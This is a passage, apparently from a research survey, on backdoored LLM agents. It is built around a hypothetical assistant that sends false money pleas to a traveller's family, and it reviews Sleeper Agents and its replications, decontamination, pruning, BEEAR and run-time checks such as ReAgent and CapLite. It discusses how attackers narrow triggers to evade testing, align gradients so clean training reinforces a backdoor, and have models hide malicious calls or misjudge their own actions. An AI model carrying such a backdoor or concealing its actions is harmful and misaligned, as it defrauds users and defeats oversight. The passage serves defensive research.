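| BAIT | Output probabilities | No, only on text | Each plea has different names and wording |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | No, only on text and code | A trip can be described in many ways |

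Targeted testing may be more useful than any of these detectors. A tester can create invented users with full mailboxes, calendars and contact lists, let the assistant work for them, and record every message it tries to send. If one calendar in ten contains a trip abroad, and such a trip triggers the backdoor 85% of the time, 34 tests give a 95% chance of at least one false plea. The tester does not have to guess the trigger, but the invented users' lives must be as varied as real ones. A date trigger is also easy to test for, because the tester can move the clock forward. SilentCall's agents would almost certainly have failed the first test with the clock set to 2026.

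Pallakonda and colleagues recommend stress-testing an agent by varying the context, tools and temperature, and testing more intensively wherever its behaviour starts to change. They say how to build such a test is still an open question.

An attacker can respond by narrowing the trigger, for example to a trip abroad by someone who banks with a particular company. If only one traveller in a thousand meets the extra condition, the tester needs about a thousand times as many invented users, but the fraud also reaches only a thousandth as many victims. An attacker can avoid this trade-off by using a trigger string sent by email, because the string will not appear in the tests and the attacker can later send it to any number of people.

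## Experiments on removing a backdoor by changing the model

A buyer who has an agent's weights can train the agent further, whether or not any test has found a backdoor. The simplest remedy is to fine-tune it on clean data, which may remove the behavior it learned from the poisoned examples. The buyer does not need to know the trigger, and many developers fine-tune downloaded models anyway.

### Further training on clean data

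Wang and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors from their computer and shopping agents. They used half of the original data to plant the backdoors, a separate 30% to clean the agents, and the remaining 20% for testing. They cleaned each agent once assuming the defender knew which layers the attack had changed, and once assuming the defender did not.

Afterwards, the agents still performed the planted operation in 90% to 100% of triggered cases. Across the 12 combinations of model, task and defender's knowledge, the rate stayed the same in seven, fell in three and rose in two. No change exceeded six percentage points, which is one or two cases if the tests were as small as the figures suggest. But Wang and colleagues tested only one recipe, which adjusts a small part of the weights, so a stronger one might have worked better.

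A little calculus shows why clean data can leave a backdoor alone. Let $C(\theta)$ be the loss on clean examples. Let $B(\theta)$ be the loss on triggered examples with the payload as the desired output, so that the backdoor weakens as $B$ rises. One step of clean training with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla C$, and therefore

$$B(\theta-\eta\nabla C)-B(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\nabla B\cdot\nabla C$$

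The gradient $\nabla$ of a loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let $B$ be the loss on the backdoor behavior and $C$ the loss on the clean task. Training on clean examples weakens the backdoor only if $\nabla B\cdot\nabla C$ is negative, because learning the clean task then moves the weights away from the payload. But the clean examples contain no trigger and the agent already handles most of them well, so $\nabla C$ is small and may have little to do with the payload.

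An attacker can also try to make the product positive, so that clean training reinforces the backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent attack by Cui and colleagues that aligns the gradients of the poisoned examples with those of the clean task. Even without deliberate alignment, clean post-training strengthened some of the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining.

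### Sleeper Agents and its replications

The best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor is "Sleeper Agents", which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. Anthropic later tested its linear probes on the paper's text-only models. One type of model repeated a hostile sentence when triggered by a fixed marker before the user's request.

Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training, and none removed the backdoors. They used supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searched for inputs that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. The models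 then looked safe in testing but still contained the backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors lasted longer in larger models, although they compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. Backdoors also lasted longer in models trained on examples in which the model had first reasoned in a private scratchpad, even when the experimenters had deleted this reasoning from the examples, a step called distillation.

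Other researchers then had trouble reproducing such durable backdoors. A replication titled *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* planted the hostile-sentence backdoor in two open Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and tried to remove it in two ways. One was fine-tuning on ordinary answers written by another model. The other, "pirate training", used the same requests with pirate-style answers. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its ability on three standard benchmarks.

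| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled reasoning | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No reasoning | Survived | Removed |
| 70 billion | Distilled reasoning, different optimizer | Survived | Removed |
| 8 billion | Distilled reasoning | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No reasoning | Survived | Survived |

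An optimizer is the procedure that turns the loss into changes to the weights. Replacing the usual one with SOAP was enough to make the backdoor in the large model resistant to training on ordinary answers. In the table, backdoors planted without reasoning were also harder to remove, which contradicts the original results. The small model was at least as resistant as the large one, but this is weak evidence according to the replication, and other groups have found small models easier to clean.

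The researchers also tested sleeper agents that three others, including Sara Price, had built. Training on ordinary answers removed those backdoors with little loss of ability. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes one of Price's models as a reconstruction of the original design on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Pirate training probably works because the new style spreads to every input, including triggered ones. In the notation above, it makes $\nabla C$ large and gives it some effect on triggered behaviour. But when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. So "removed" in the table means that the payload stopped appearing, though the link between trigger and payload was still somewhere in the weights. A company that cleaned an assistant this way would have to undo the pirate style before selling it,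 which could restore the backdoor.

Some backdoors also came back without any change of style. In several runs that trained the model on ordinary answers, the payload disappeared or became much rarer early on, then reappeared as training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen. A defender who stopped at the low point would have recorded a success, but later fine-tuning might have brought the backdoor back.

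Pirate training worked much faster at a higher learning rate. At a rate of 0.0003, it suppressed the payload in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. Higher rates also do more damage to the model. When the researchers retrained all the weights of the most resistant small model at an especially high rate, pirate training only halved the payload's frequency, and the model's score on a mathematics test fell by over 20%.

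The replication does not refute the original, because Hubinger and colleagues used Anthropic's own Claude models, which had not yet had safety training, and never tried pirate training. But the replication shows that how durable a backdoor is depends on details a buyer cannot see, such as the supplier's optimizer.

### Planting a second backdoor and unlearning it

In their decontamination study, Huang and colleagues tested what happens to an unknown backdoor in a tool-calling agent when the defender plants a second backdoor and then trains the second one away. Other researchers had proposed this as a defence for language models, on the theory that the new backdoor would overwrite the old one and the training would then remove both.

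All the agents used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, and worked in AgentDyn, a simulated environment for tasks in daily life, banking and office work. The triggers were the user's city or network address, both of which appear in the agent's standing instructions, and the language or formality of the user's request. The seven payloads included transferring money, changing a password and emailing an outsider. An attack counted as successful if the environment's state showed that the agent had carried out the action.

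This setting is unusually close to the fraudulent assistant. Its backdoor emails an outsider when the user is in a certain city, while the fraudulent assistant writes to emergency contacts when the user is on a trip abroad. The two differ mainly in what the message says and who receives it.

Huang and colleagues planted backdoors by splicing together recorded runs. In each poisoned trace, the agent responded to the trigger by writing a fixed phrase that announced it, then performed the malicious action and returned to the user's task. They mixed these traces with an equal number of clean ones. Most of the backdoors fired in nearly all triggered cases and never without the trigger, but several success rates were between 88% and 94%, and one backdoor misfired in 18% of untriggered cases.

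The announcement allowed them to measure two things separately: whether the agent still recognised the trigger, and whether it still carried out the payload.

They then acted as a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the payload, and fine-tuned each agent to respond to a different trigger with a different action. Huang and colleagues describe this second payload as benign, but it came from the same list of harmful actions as the first. Fine-tuning failed to implant the second backdoor in 15 of 115 attempts. The other 100 ended as follows.

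| State of the original backdoor | Cases | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Payload in under 5% of triggered cases, trigger no longer recognised |
| Rerouted | 19 | Payload in at most 5%, trigger still recognised in at least half |
| Partly preserved | 10 | Anything in between |
| Persistent | 15 | Payload in at least half of triggered cases |

The old trigger set off the defender's payload at least half the time in only eight of the 19 "rerouted" cases, fewer than the label suggests. In many of the rest, the agent announced the trigger and then did little or nothing about it. In some "erased" cases, the old trigger still had an effect, because it set off the defender's payload without any announcement.

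In the third phase, the defender removed the second backdoor by training the model on traces in which its trigger was present but the agent behaved properly. Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of proper behaviour. In 22 runs, the traces showed the agent completing the user's task. In the other 18, they showed it acknowledging the trigger, declining the malicious action and then completing the task. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of the 22 runs with the first method and 14 of the 18 with the second, although none of the training examples included that backdoor. Clean performance fell only slightly, by an average of four percentage points with the first method. The unaltered model completed only 50% to 69% of the tasks, depending on the type of work.

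These 40 runs make the method look somewhat more effective than it is because, according to Huang and colleagues, they lean towards backdoors that had not fully persisted after the second phase. The study also has no group of backdoored agents that received only ordinary clean training. Some of the 56 erasures might have happened with any further fine-tuning, so the experiment cannot show how much the second backdoor contributed.

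### What decided whether the original backdoor lasted

When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages, the original backdoor was always either erased or rerouted. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the announcement, which used the same phrase for all triggers of one type. The second round of training taught the agent to take a new action after that phrase instead of the old one.

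Guessing the type of trigger may not be enough for a defender facing a real attacker, who has no reason to make the agent announce its trigger in a standard phrase. Without that phrase, the old and new backdoors might have much less in common. The result would be more useful if it also held for backdoors that don't announce their triggers.

The teacher model, which produced the poisoned traces, also seemed to affect whether a backdoor survived the second round of training. Huang and colleagues took the five most persistent backdoors from the daily-life tasks and planted them again, using traces from a different teacher. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the second round of training erased four of the five. The earlier versions had survived the same training with success rates of 54% to 77%. Backdoors that work equally well at first can therefore differ greatly in how hard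 they are to remove. Huang and colleagues call the teacher's effect a tendency because they tested so few cases.

Backdoors planted together were harder to remove. When an agent contained two, three or four at once, the second phase erased 28 of 78 (36%), compared with 56% of single ones. Training away the defender's own backdoor still made the original ones fire less than 5% of the time in 19 of 21 cases. When Huang and colleagues gave the defender one of the original triggers, unlearning that backdoor always worked and also removed 52 of the 60 others in the same agents. The failures mostly involved one trigger, the network address. After the defender removed a backdoor with that trigger, another that transferred money when the user wrote in French still fired every time.

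Neither the kind of task nor the choice between adjusting all the weights and adjusting a small add-on reliably predicted what would happen.

### Why the decontamination results look better than those of 2024

Huang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and "Sleeper Agents" all used different defences, which may explain why the first study appears to contradict the other two. The clean data of Wang and colleagues contained no triggers or payloads of any kind. Huang and colleagues trained their agents first to take a malicious action in response to a trigger and then not to, which probably changes some of the same weights as the original backdoor. In the notation above, $\nabla B\cdot\nabla C$ is more likely to be negative.

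The backdoors also differed in how thoroughly the attacker had trained them. Huang and colleagues appear to have planted each backdoor with about 2,000 traces, including clean ones, judging by the number of training steps. The replication of "Sleeper Agents" used between 100,000 and 470,000 examples and found that longer training by the attacker generally made a backdoor harder to remove. A supplier that publishes finished weights can afford such training.

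In these studies, part of a backdoor can remain after its payload stops. Huang and colleagues examined one cleaned agent with a technique that estimates which words each layer of the model is promoting. The final layers favoured a normal reply, but words connected with the original trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted in the middle layers. Agents that the defender trained to acknowledge the second trigger and decline still recognised it in every case but no longer carried out the action. It is unknown whether an attacker could use such traces to revive a backdoor, but the hostile sentence did return after pirate training, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

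### Pruning idle units

Other methods look for the part of the model that contains the backdoor. Fine-Pruning, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018 for image recognition, assumes that some of a model's internal units respond to the trigger and do little else. The defender proceeds in three steps:

1. Run the model on clean examples and record how strongly each unit responds on average.
2. Switch off the least active units one after another, until clean performance starts to suffer.
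3. Fine-tune what is left on clean data.

If $h_k(x)$ is the output of unit $k$ for input $x$, the first step ranks the units by

$$\bar a_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|h_k(x_i)\right|$$

The second step does something that clean fine-tuning cannot. Suppose a unit passes its output on through a weight $w_k$, so that it contributes $w_kh_k(x)$ to the next layer's input $z$. The gradient for that weight is

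$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_k}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z}\,h_k(x)$$

If the unit's output $h_k(x)$ is zero on every clean example, the gradient is also zero, so training on those examples leaves the weight as the attacker set it. Pruning the unit removes the weight.

An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into units that the model also needs for ordinary work. Those units are active on clean examples, so pruning leaves them in place, but fine-tuning can change them. Pruning and fine-tuning therefore each cover a weakness of the other. Huang and colleagues summarise the 2018 results similarly, saying that either step alone may fail against a sophisticated backdoor, while the combination can weaken or remove some attacks.

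Fine-Pruning needs the weights and clean data, as Pallakonda and colleagues point out. For the fraudulent assistant, the clean data would be ordinary mail and calendars, some of which mention trips abroad. The units that respond to a trip would therefore be active and would survive pruning. The method could still work if separate units connect the trip to the plea for money. Leaving every trip out of the clean data would expose more idle units, but pruning them would also damage the assistant's ability to plan a journey.

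### Searching for a perturbation that stands in for the trigger

BEEAR (Zeng et al., 2024) tries to reproduce the trigger's effect without finding the trigger. A trigger changes the model's internal activations, which leads to the payload, so the defender looks for a small change $\delta$ that has the same effect when added to the activations at one layer. The method alternates between two steps.

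In the first step, the weights stay fixed and the defender searches for the change that best brings out the unwanted behaviour $y^-$ on ordinary requests:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb E_x\left[\mathcal L\left(f_\theta(x;\delta),\,y^-\right)\right]$$

In the second step, the change stays fixed and the defender trains the model to behave properly in spite of it, while also practising ordinary tasks:

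$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_x\left[\mathcal L\left(f_\theta(x;\delta^*),\,y^+\right)\right]+\mathbb E_{\text{clean}}\left[\mathcal L\left(f_\theta(x),\,y\right)\right]$$

Here $y^+$ is the proper response. The second term protects performance on clean inputs, because a model that resisted every disturbance by ignoring its input would be useless. The defender then searches for a new $\delta$ against the improved model and repeats the cycle.

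Adversarial training in "Sleeper Agents" searched for text that made the model misbehave. Such a search can miss the real trigger, and training on the text it finds can then teach the model to misbehave only for the exact trigger. BEEAR searches among activations instead, where a single change might have the same effect as many triggers. The defender also does not have to translate that change back into a trigger that a person can understand, which was a difficulty for Qin and colleagues in trigger reconstruction.

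The defender has to know what the unwanted behaviour looks like. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes one of the test models released with BEEAR. The model drops its safety rules when a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* is placed around a request. A defender can easily describe that payload in advance, because developers already know which requests a model should refuse. A fraudulent assistant's payload is harder to describe. A buyer who fears false pleas for money can write examples of them, but training against those examples might do nothing about a backdoor that forwards bank statements.

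### Merging, simulated triggers and consistency training

If the defender has a clean model of the same design, another option is to average the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{clean}},\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

A smaller $\lambda$ weakens the backdoor more, but also weakens everything else the suspect model learned. Fine-mixing, from 2022, combines this kind of averaging with further training on clean data, which can restore some of the lost skill. A buyer of the assistant could probably get the base model that the supplier started from. That model would lack the assistant's training in mail and calendars, so the buyer would have to teach it much of the job again. The base model might also contain its own backdoor, which averaging would preserve.

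Huang and colleagues list two other approaches. FTSAM changes the optimizer used in clean fine-tuning. SANDE trains a simulated trigger to stand in for the unknown one, then removes the behaviour the simulated trigger sets off. Like Huang and colleagues' own procedure, SANDE gives the defender a known trigger to work on.

Consistency training penalises the model when irrelevant additions to a request change its response. This could weaken a trigger that is an odd phrase. A trigger such as the owner's trip abroad is harder to weaken, because a good assistant should take trips into account, for instance by not offering a meeting while its owner is on a plane. Training the assistant to ignore trips would remove this useful skill along with the backdoor.

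### When the buyer does not know the trigger

Suppose a company buys the fraudulent assistant, including its weights, and follows the procedure of Huang and colleagues. It trains the assistant to create a harmless calendar entry whenever the user writes in formal language, then trains it to stop. In tests with formal requests, the assistant no longer creates the entry. The company now knows that its own backdoor is gone, but not what the assistant will do when a trip abroad appears in the calendar.

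The experiments give some idea of how reliably the removal of the defender's own backdoor indicates that the original is gone too. In all 40 runs of the third phase, the defender's backdoor ended with a success rate of 2% or less, but in five of them the original still had a success rate of 5% or more. A defender who measured only their own backdoor would therefore have been wrongly reassured in one run out of eight.

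This can be turned into a rough estimate of the remaining risk. Let $q$ be the probability that the assistant had a backdoor at the start and $r$ the probability that the procedure removes it. If no test ever includes the trigger, the tests say nothing either way, and the probability that a backdoor remains is

$$q(1-r)$$

With an invented $q$ of 10% and an $r$ of 35 in 40, the result is about 1.3%. If $r$ were only 30%, it would be 7%. The company cannot measure $r$ for its own assistant. The figure of 35 in 40 comes from experiments on backdoors that researchers built in one small model, with triggers that the agent announced. A careful attacker would try to build a more durable backdoor.

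Even a defender who knows the trigger has to test it many times. AgentDyn has only 16 banking tasks. If a backdoor never fires in 16 triggered tests, its true success rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. A 5% threshold may also be too high for a product with many users. If 50,000 users go abroad in a month and the payload appears in 4% of those cases, the assistant will send false pleas to about 2,000 families.

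*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that a trigger can be a particular tool, a set of permissions or a condition that builds up over several turns of conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore cannot certify how it will behave inside an agent. The company would have to test the cleaned assistant with its real tools and memory, and repeat the tests after each update, because later training can bring back a suppressed backdoor.

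The company could improve its chances by choosing clean data that covers likely triggers. It could reuse the invented users that the previous section proposed for testing. If their calendars include trips abroad, and the training traces show the assistant simply arranging the meeting, clean fine-tuning directly penalises the false plea. This amounts to unlearning a backdoor whose trigger the defender has guessed, which worked every time in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The fine-tuning would also preserve the assistant's ability to deal with trips.

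The guess has to be specific enough, though. If the attacker had limited the trigger to trips by customers of one bank, traces about other travellers would teach the assistant nothing new, because it already behaves properly for them. A date trigger like SilentCall's would also survive if every training trace carried this year's date.

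## Experiments on stopping the triggered action at run time

The fraudulent assistant does no harm until it sends a message from its owner's account. Checking each tool call before the software executes it can stop that message, even if nobody knows the trigger or suspects a backdoor. The check doesn't require access to the model's weights.

Few researchers have built such checks for backdoors. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes dedicated defences for agents as comparatively scarce. Many of the results below therefore come from testing checks against prompt injection, on models without a backdoor.

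### Comparing the agent's thoughts, actions and request

ReAgent, the defence proposed in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, checks for two kinds of inconsistency. The first is a mismatch between the agent's thought and the action that follows it, which ReAgent checks for throughout the run. If the thought is about finding a file but the action deletes one, ReAgent flags the run.

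The second is a mismatch between the user's request and the agent's plan, and ReAgent looks for it when the task is finished. The model $\mathcal{M}$ receives the agent's thoughts, $T_1$ to $T_n$, and reconstructs the request that would explain them:

$$q'=\mathcal{M}(T_1,\dots,T_n)$$

ReAgent then compares $q'$ with the user's real request $q$. The request reconstructed from the assistant's thoughts might be "find a free hour, write to my colleague and ask my family for money", although the user asked only for the first two.

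An attacker would find it hard to evade both comparisons. If the backdoor changes only the action, the thought no longer matches it, and if it also changes the thought, the plea is likely to show up in the reconstructed request.

The agent's own model makes both comparisons, guided by a few worked examples, and explains each verdict. In one test, requiring an explanation cut false alarms from 38% to 6% and undetected attacks from 14% to 10%.

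The main experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Half of each agent's task data was poisoned. The triggers were ordinary words in the user's request, and the payloads deleted files, deleted database rows or bought a particular brand of sneakers. An attack counted as successful if the agent took the malicious action and ReAgent missed it. The ranges below cover the three models.

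| Task | What the backdoor changed | Attack success rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer commands | Action only | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Computer commands | Thought and action | 24–30% | 4–5% |
| Database | Action only | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Database | Thought and action | 4–10% | 6–8% |
| Shopping | Action only | 10–48% | 12–22% |
| Shopping | Thought and action | 12–37% | 16–24% |

SelfCheckGPT, an older method that compares several responses to the same request, missed 52% to 94% of the attacks. On the command task with the stronger GPT-4o, ReAgent missed 12% of the attacks and raised false alarms in 6% of clean runs.

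Shopping had the most false alarms. One cause was loose wording, as when the reconstruction replaced "below $40" in the request with "within my price range". People speak to personal assistants just as loosely, so at a similar rate, false alarms would interrupt about one job in six.

ReAgent also has trouble when the payload fits the request. The paper acknowledges that buying the favoured brand still fulfils a request to buy sneakers. The false plea should be easier to catch, because a request for a meeting doesn't require it.

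ReAgent needs no retraining, but it needs more computation. If each comparison and the reconstruction take one model call each, a task with $n$ steps needs $n+2$ extra calls. A greater drawback is that the second comparison comes after the task has ended, when the database rows are gone or the plea has reached the family. The success rates in the table therefore measure how often ReAgent detected an attack, and it may not have stopped every attack it detected. An assistant could hold its outgoing messages until the comparison is complete, which would delay them slightly.

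### When the checking model has the backdoor

ReAgent relies on the suspect model to check its own behaviour. It assumes that a backdoored agent keeps its general ability to analyse and explain, since nobody would use it otherwise. But a model can analyse most cases well and still give the wrong verdict when the trigger is present.

A supplier who controls the training could also teach an agent to give false verdicts about its malicious actions. The experiments do not rule this out, because their poisoned data taught only the actions. SilentCall's agents learned to leave the malicious call out of their replies without any reward for doing so, which suggests that false verdicts would not be hard to teach.

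Suppose a triggered assistant writes the plea with probability $s$ and the checker misses it with probability $m$, so the plea gets through with probability $sm$. If the checker is independent, a tester can estimate $m$ by showing it sample pleas. But if it has the same backdoor, $m$ may be 5% in those tests and close to 100% when the trigger is present.

ReAgent can also compare the two requests using automatic text-similarity measures, which do not rely on the suspect model. These measures worked poorly because a malicious run may change the reconstructed request by only a word or two, such as a brand name. An independent check therefore needs either another capable model or fixed rules in code.

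### Screening by a separate model

A model from another supplier is unlikely to share the backdoor, unless both suppliers built on the same poisoned model, but it may still miss the payload. Boisvert and colleagues used two guard models, Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, to inspect what their backdoored agents read and did. In the customer-service job, the attack success rate was 100% with or without a guard. On the websites, it was 92% without a guard, 85% with LlamaFirewall and 93% with Granite Guardian.

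Boisvert and colleagues attribute this failure to the guards judging each input and output in isolation. Sending a customer's details to another system can be part of the job, and only the request and the earlier steps show whether it is. The reviewing model that Pallakonda and colleagues used reads the conversation. Their monitor caught every instance of the one payload they tested, with 1.73% false alarms, and added about half a second per call. But that payload was an upload of login credentials, which looks suspicious in almost any conversation, so the result may not extend to actions that look ordinary, such as sending a message to the user's mother.

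Monitoring the suspect model's internal activity has not worked well either. Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, which flags activations that align unusually strongly with the changes made by fine-tuning. It caught every malicious case but also flagged 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks, because the clean data used to calibrate it differed from the test tasks. Feng and colleagues compared agents' output probabilities with those of a reference model and concluded from this preliminary test that such defences do not carry over directly from plain language models to agents.

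The simplest screen checks only whether a tool call names an existing tool and gives arguments of the right type. This catches broken calls, but an attacker has good reason to plant valid ones because, as Boisvert and colleagues point out, the software would not execute a malformed action. The fraudulent assistant's false plea would pass the check, since it is a well-formed message to a real address.

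### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs for its task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that agents typically have the same access to every tool, whether or not the current task requires it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides the principle into levels, several of which would protect the assistant's owner. If the user asks the assistant to send a note to a colleague, the software could hide the emergency contacts from the model, permit only one message, or permit messages only to that colleague. Any of these would block the plea in the running example and still let the assistant send the note.

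Removing whole tools is a less selective defense. *NOMOS* (2026) compared it with a gate that checks each tool call against a written policy. The comparison used AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection in simulated offices, banks and travel services. When the agent was limited to a set of tools chosen for each task, 11.8% of attacks still succeeded, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 20.8 percentage points because the agent sometimes lost tools it needed. The gate stopped every attack and reduced task completion by 8.3 points.

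*AIRGuard* (2026) tested run-time permission checks against another set of attacks on agents. With these checks, the attacks succeeded 8.8% and 9.9% of the time on two GPT models, compared with 18.7% to 26.4% with two earlier defences. In 10 runs on one model and 12 on the other, ARGUS, one of the earlier defences, blocked part of the attack but the attack still succeeded. A permission check for the assistant would have to cover email, text messages and every other way of reaching the contacts, or the assistant could switch to an unguarded one.

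### Rules on recipients and content

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, enforce recipient rules in ordinary code. Before the agent reads any mail or files, the model sees only the request and the tool descriptions, and lists every call that would change something. The agent then looks up what it needs, but it cannot add to that list. If $W(q)$ is the list, the code executes a call $c$ only when

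$$c\in W(q)\quad\text{and}\quad a\in G(q)\cup U\ \text{ for every protected argument } a \text{ of } c$$

Protected arguments are those that determine whom or what the call affects, such as recipients and amounts of money. $G(q)$ contains the values stated in the request, and $U$ contains the values the user has confirmed.

Xu and colleagues tested CapLite on AgentDojo with 15 open models of up to 35 billion parameters. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 16.7% against unprotected agents. Both halves of the rule were needed to stop every attack. In tests on eight of the models, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded without the check on arguments, and 53 succeeded when the model could add calls after reading. However, agents under attack completed only 29% of their tasks with CapLite, compared with 50% without it.

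These tests used injected text and models without backdoors, but the design should also stop much of what a backdoored assistant could do. If the trigger is a trip in the calendar, the model sees the trip only after the list of calls is final. If the trigger is in the request, the model could add a call that sends a plea to the emergency contacts, but their addresses would not be in the request, so the code would refuse the call or ask the user.

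CapLite does not restrict the text of messages. When a user says "tell my mother I've landed" and gives her address, the recipient is legitimate, but a backdoored model could still add a plea for money.

A looser rule that permits messages to anyone in the address book would not help, because emergency contacts are on file by definition. *TACT-Bench* (2026) describes this weakness in a rule-based guard that checks a call's arguments but has no access to the conversation. In one case, the call appeared to comply with the rules because the destination was a verified contact on file.

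Content rules could block bank details and payment links in messages to these contacts. The agent could easily evade a filter for particular words by rephrasing, and its plea could begin by asking the family to write to a new number, without mentioning payment.

### Why defences against prompt injection may fail

Several defences against prompt injection have the agent's own model write the rules that code then enforces. In *Progent* (2025), a model sets permissions for each tool from the user's request, and may update them after seeing the result of a tool call. This is safe only if the model is trustworthy. A backdoored assistant could read about the trip in the calendar and add the emergency contacts to the permitted recipients, and the code would enforce the changed permissions.

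Models can write poor rules even when nobody has trained them to make mistakes, as an attacker could. When Xu and colleagues had small open models write their own rules, attacks succeeded on 14 of 15 models with Progent and, with two similar defences, on 13 (IPIGuard) and 11 (DRIFT).

CaMeL, a fourth defence, is less exposed. The agent's model writes a program for the task, but the program must follow data-flow rules that CaMeL's developers wrote. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, although with one model 68% of runs produced no working program.

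Other defences mark text from outside sources so that the model will not treat it as instructions. When the backdoor is in the weights, there is no malicious instruction to mark. Altered chat templates do contain malicious instructions, but Fogel and colleagues found that marking gave no measurable protection against them. Another defence warned the model about injected instructions. It cut the attack success rate on one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

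### Confirmation by the user

The assistant's software could show the user each message to an emergency contact before sending it. It has to show the actual recipient and the full text instead of the model's summary, because a backdoored model could describe the plea as a travel update. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask the user whether to allow an action without giving any context.

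People also stop reading confirmation prompts that appear too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the user was approving. These reports cover only problems, so they cannot show how often confirmation works.

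Asking users for approval less often might help. Anthropic says it cut prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent, by 84% by letting the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. A message to relatives has to leave the sandbox, so it would still need approval, but users who see few prompts are more likely to read the one for that message.

### Why most alerts would be false

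Suppose all copies of the assistant together send 100,000 messages a day to emergency contacts, and 100 of these are fraudulent. A monitor catches 95% of the fraudulent messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The daily number of alerts is

$$0.95\times100+0.01\times99{,}900=95+999=1{,}094$$

Only 8.7% of the alerts are for actual frauds, and the monitor misses five frauds. Because honest messages are far more common than fraudulent ones, the false-alarm rate largely determines how useful the monitor is. In the table, detection stays at 95% and the two false-alarm rates come from the experiments above, though neither rate was measured on messages to relatives.

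| False-alarm rate | False alerts | All alerts | Share that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 195 | 49% |
| 1% | 999 | 1,094 | 8.7% |
| 1.73% (Pallakonda and colleagues) | 1,728 | 1,823 | 5.2% |
| 6% (ReAgent with GPT-4o) | 5,994 | 6,089 | 1.6% |

If the supplier's staff spent two minutes on each of the 1,094 alerts, they would need about 36 hours of work a day, and they would be reading private messages. The software could instead ask users to confirm only the flagged messages. About one message in 91 would need confirmation, and most users would rarely be asked.

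The 95% detection rate may also be misleading. If all 100 fraudulent messages come from the same backdoor and resemble each other, the monitor might catch nearly all of them or nearly none. However, a supplier that compares alerts across users could notice dozens of similar pleas on the same day and stop them all.

### When the user cannot answer

A genuine call for help looks much like the fraud, because both say that the owner is abroad, something has gone wrong, and the family must act quickly. The monitor's false alarms are therefore likely to fall on real emergencies. Suppose 200 of the 99,900 honest messages are urgent pleas and the monitor flags half of them. The overall false-alarm rate can still be 1%, but 100 people in trouble have to confirm their message before it goes out.

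Some users will be unable to answer a confirmation request because they are unconscious, out of signal or without their phone. The experiments with CapLite give an idea of how often tasks would fail as a result, because Xu and colleagues left every request unanswered and counted the task as failed. This happened in 84 runs without an attack, and the unprotected agent completed the same task in 41 of those cases.

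The software needs a rule for what to do when no answer comes. If it sends the message after a delay, an attacker can choose a trigger that catches the owner on a plane. If it blocks the message, a real call for help may never arrive. Let $x$ be the number of frauds and $e$ the number of real emergencies in which the user does not answer, and let $H_x$ and $H_e$ be the average harm from a delivered fraud and from a blocked call for help. Blocking does less harm overall when

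$$x\,H_x>e\,H_e$$

With 60 unanswered frauds and five unanswered emergencies, blocking is the better rule only if a lost call for help does less than 12 times as much harm as a delivered fraud. Many people would say it does much more than that, since a lost call for help can lead to a death, while a fraud costs money. The threshold of 12 also depends on the number of frauds, which the supplier does not know in advance.

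A third option avoids some of this conflict. If the user does not answer within a few minutes, software outside the model could send the contacts a fixed text that the user approved before travelling. The text might give the user's last known location, say that the assistant cannot reach them, and list numbers to call. The model would choose neither the recipients nor the wording. A backdoored assistant could still frighten the family with a false alarm, but it could not use that message to ask them for money.

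## What has been proved about hiding, finding and removing backdoors

An experiment can show that a particular detector missed a particular backdoor, but not whether a better detector would have found it. A mathematical proof can settle that question for every possible detector, if its assumptions hold. Most of the theorems below concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". Most also assume the defender uses only efficient methods, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Methods that need exponential time soon become unusable as models grow.

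### A digital signature as a trigger

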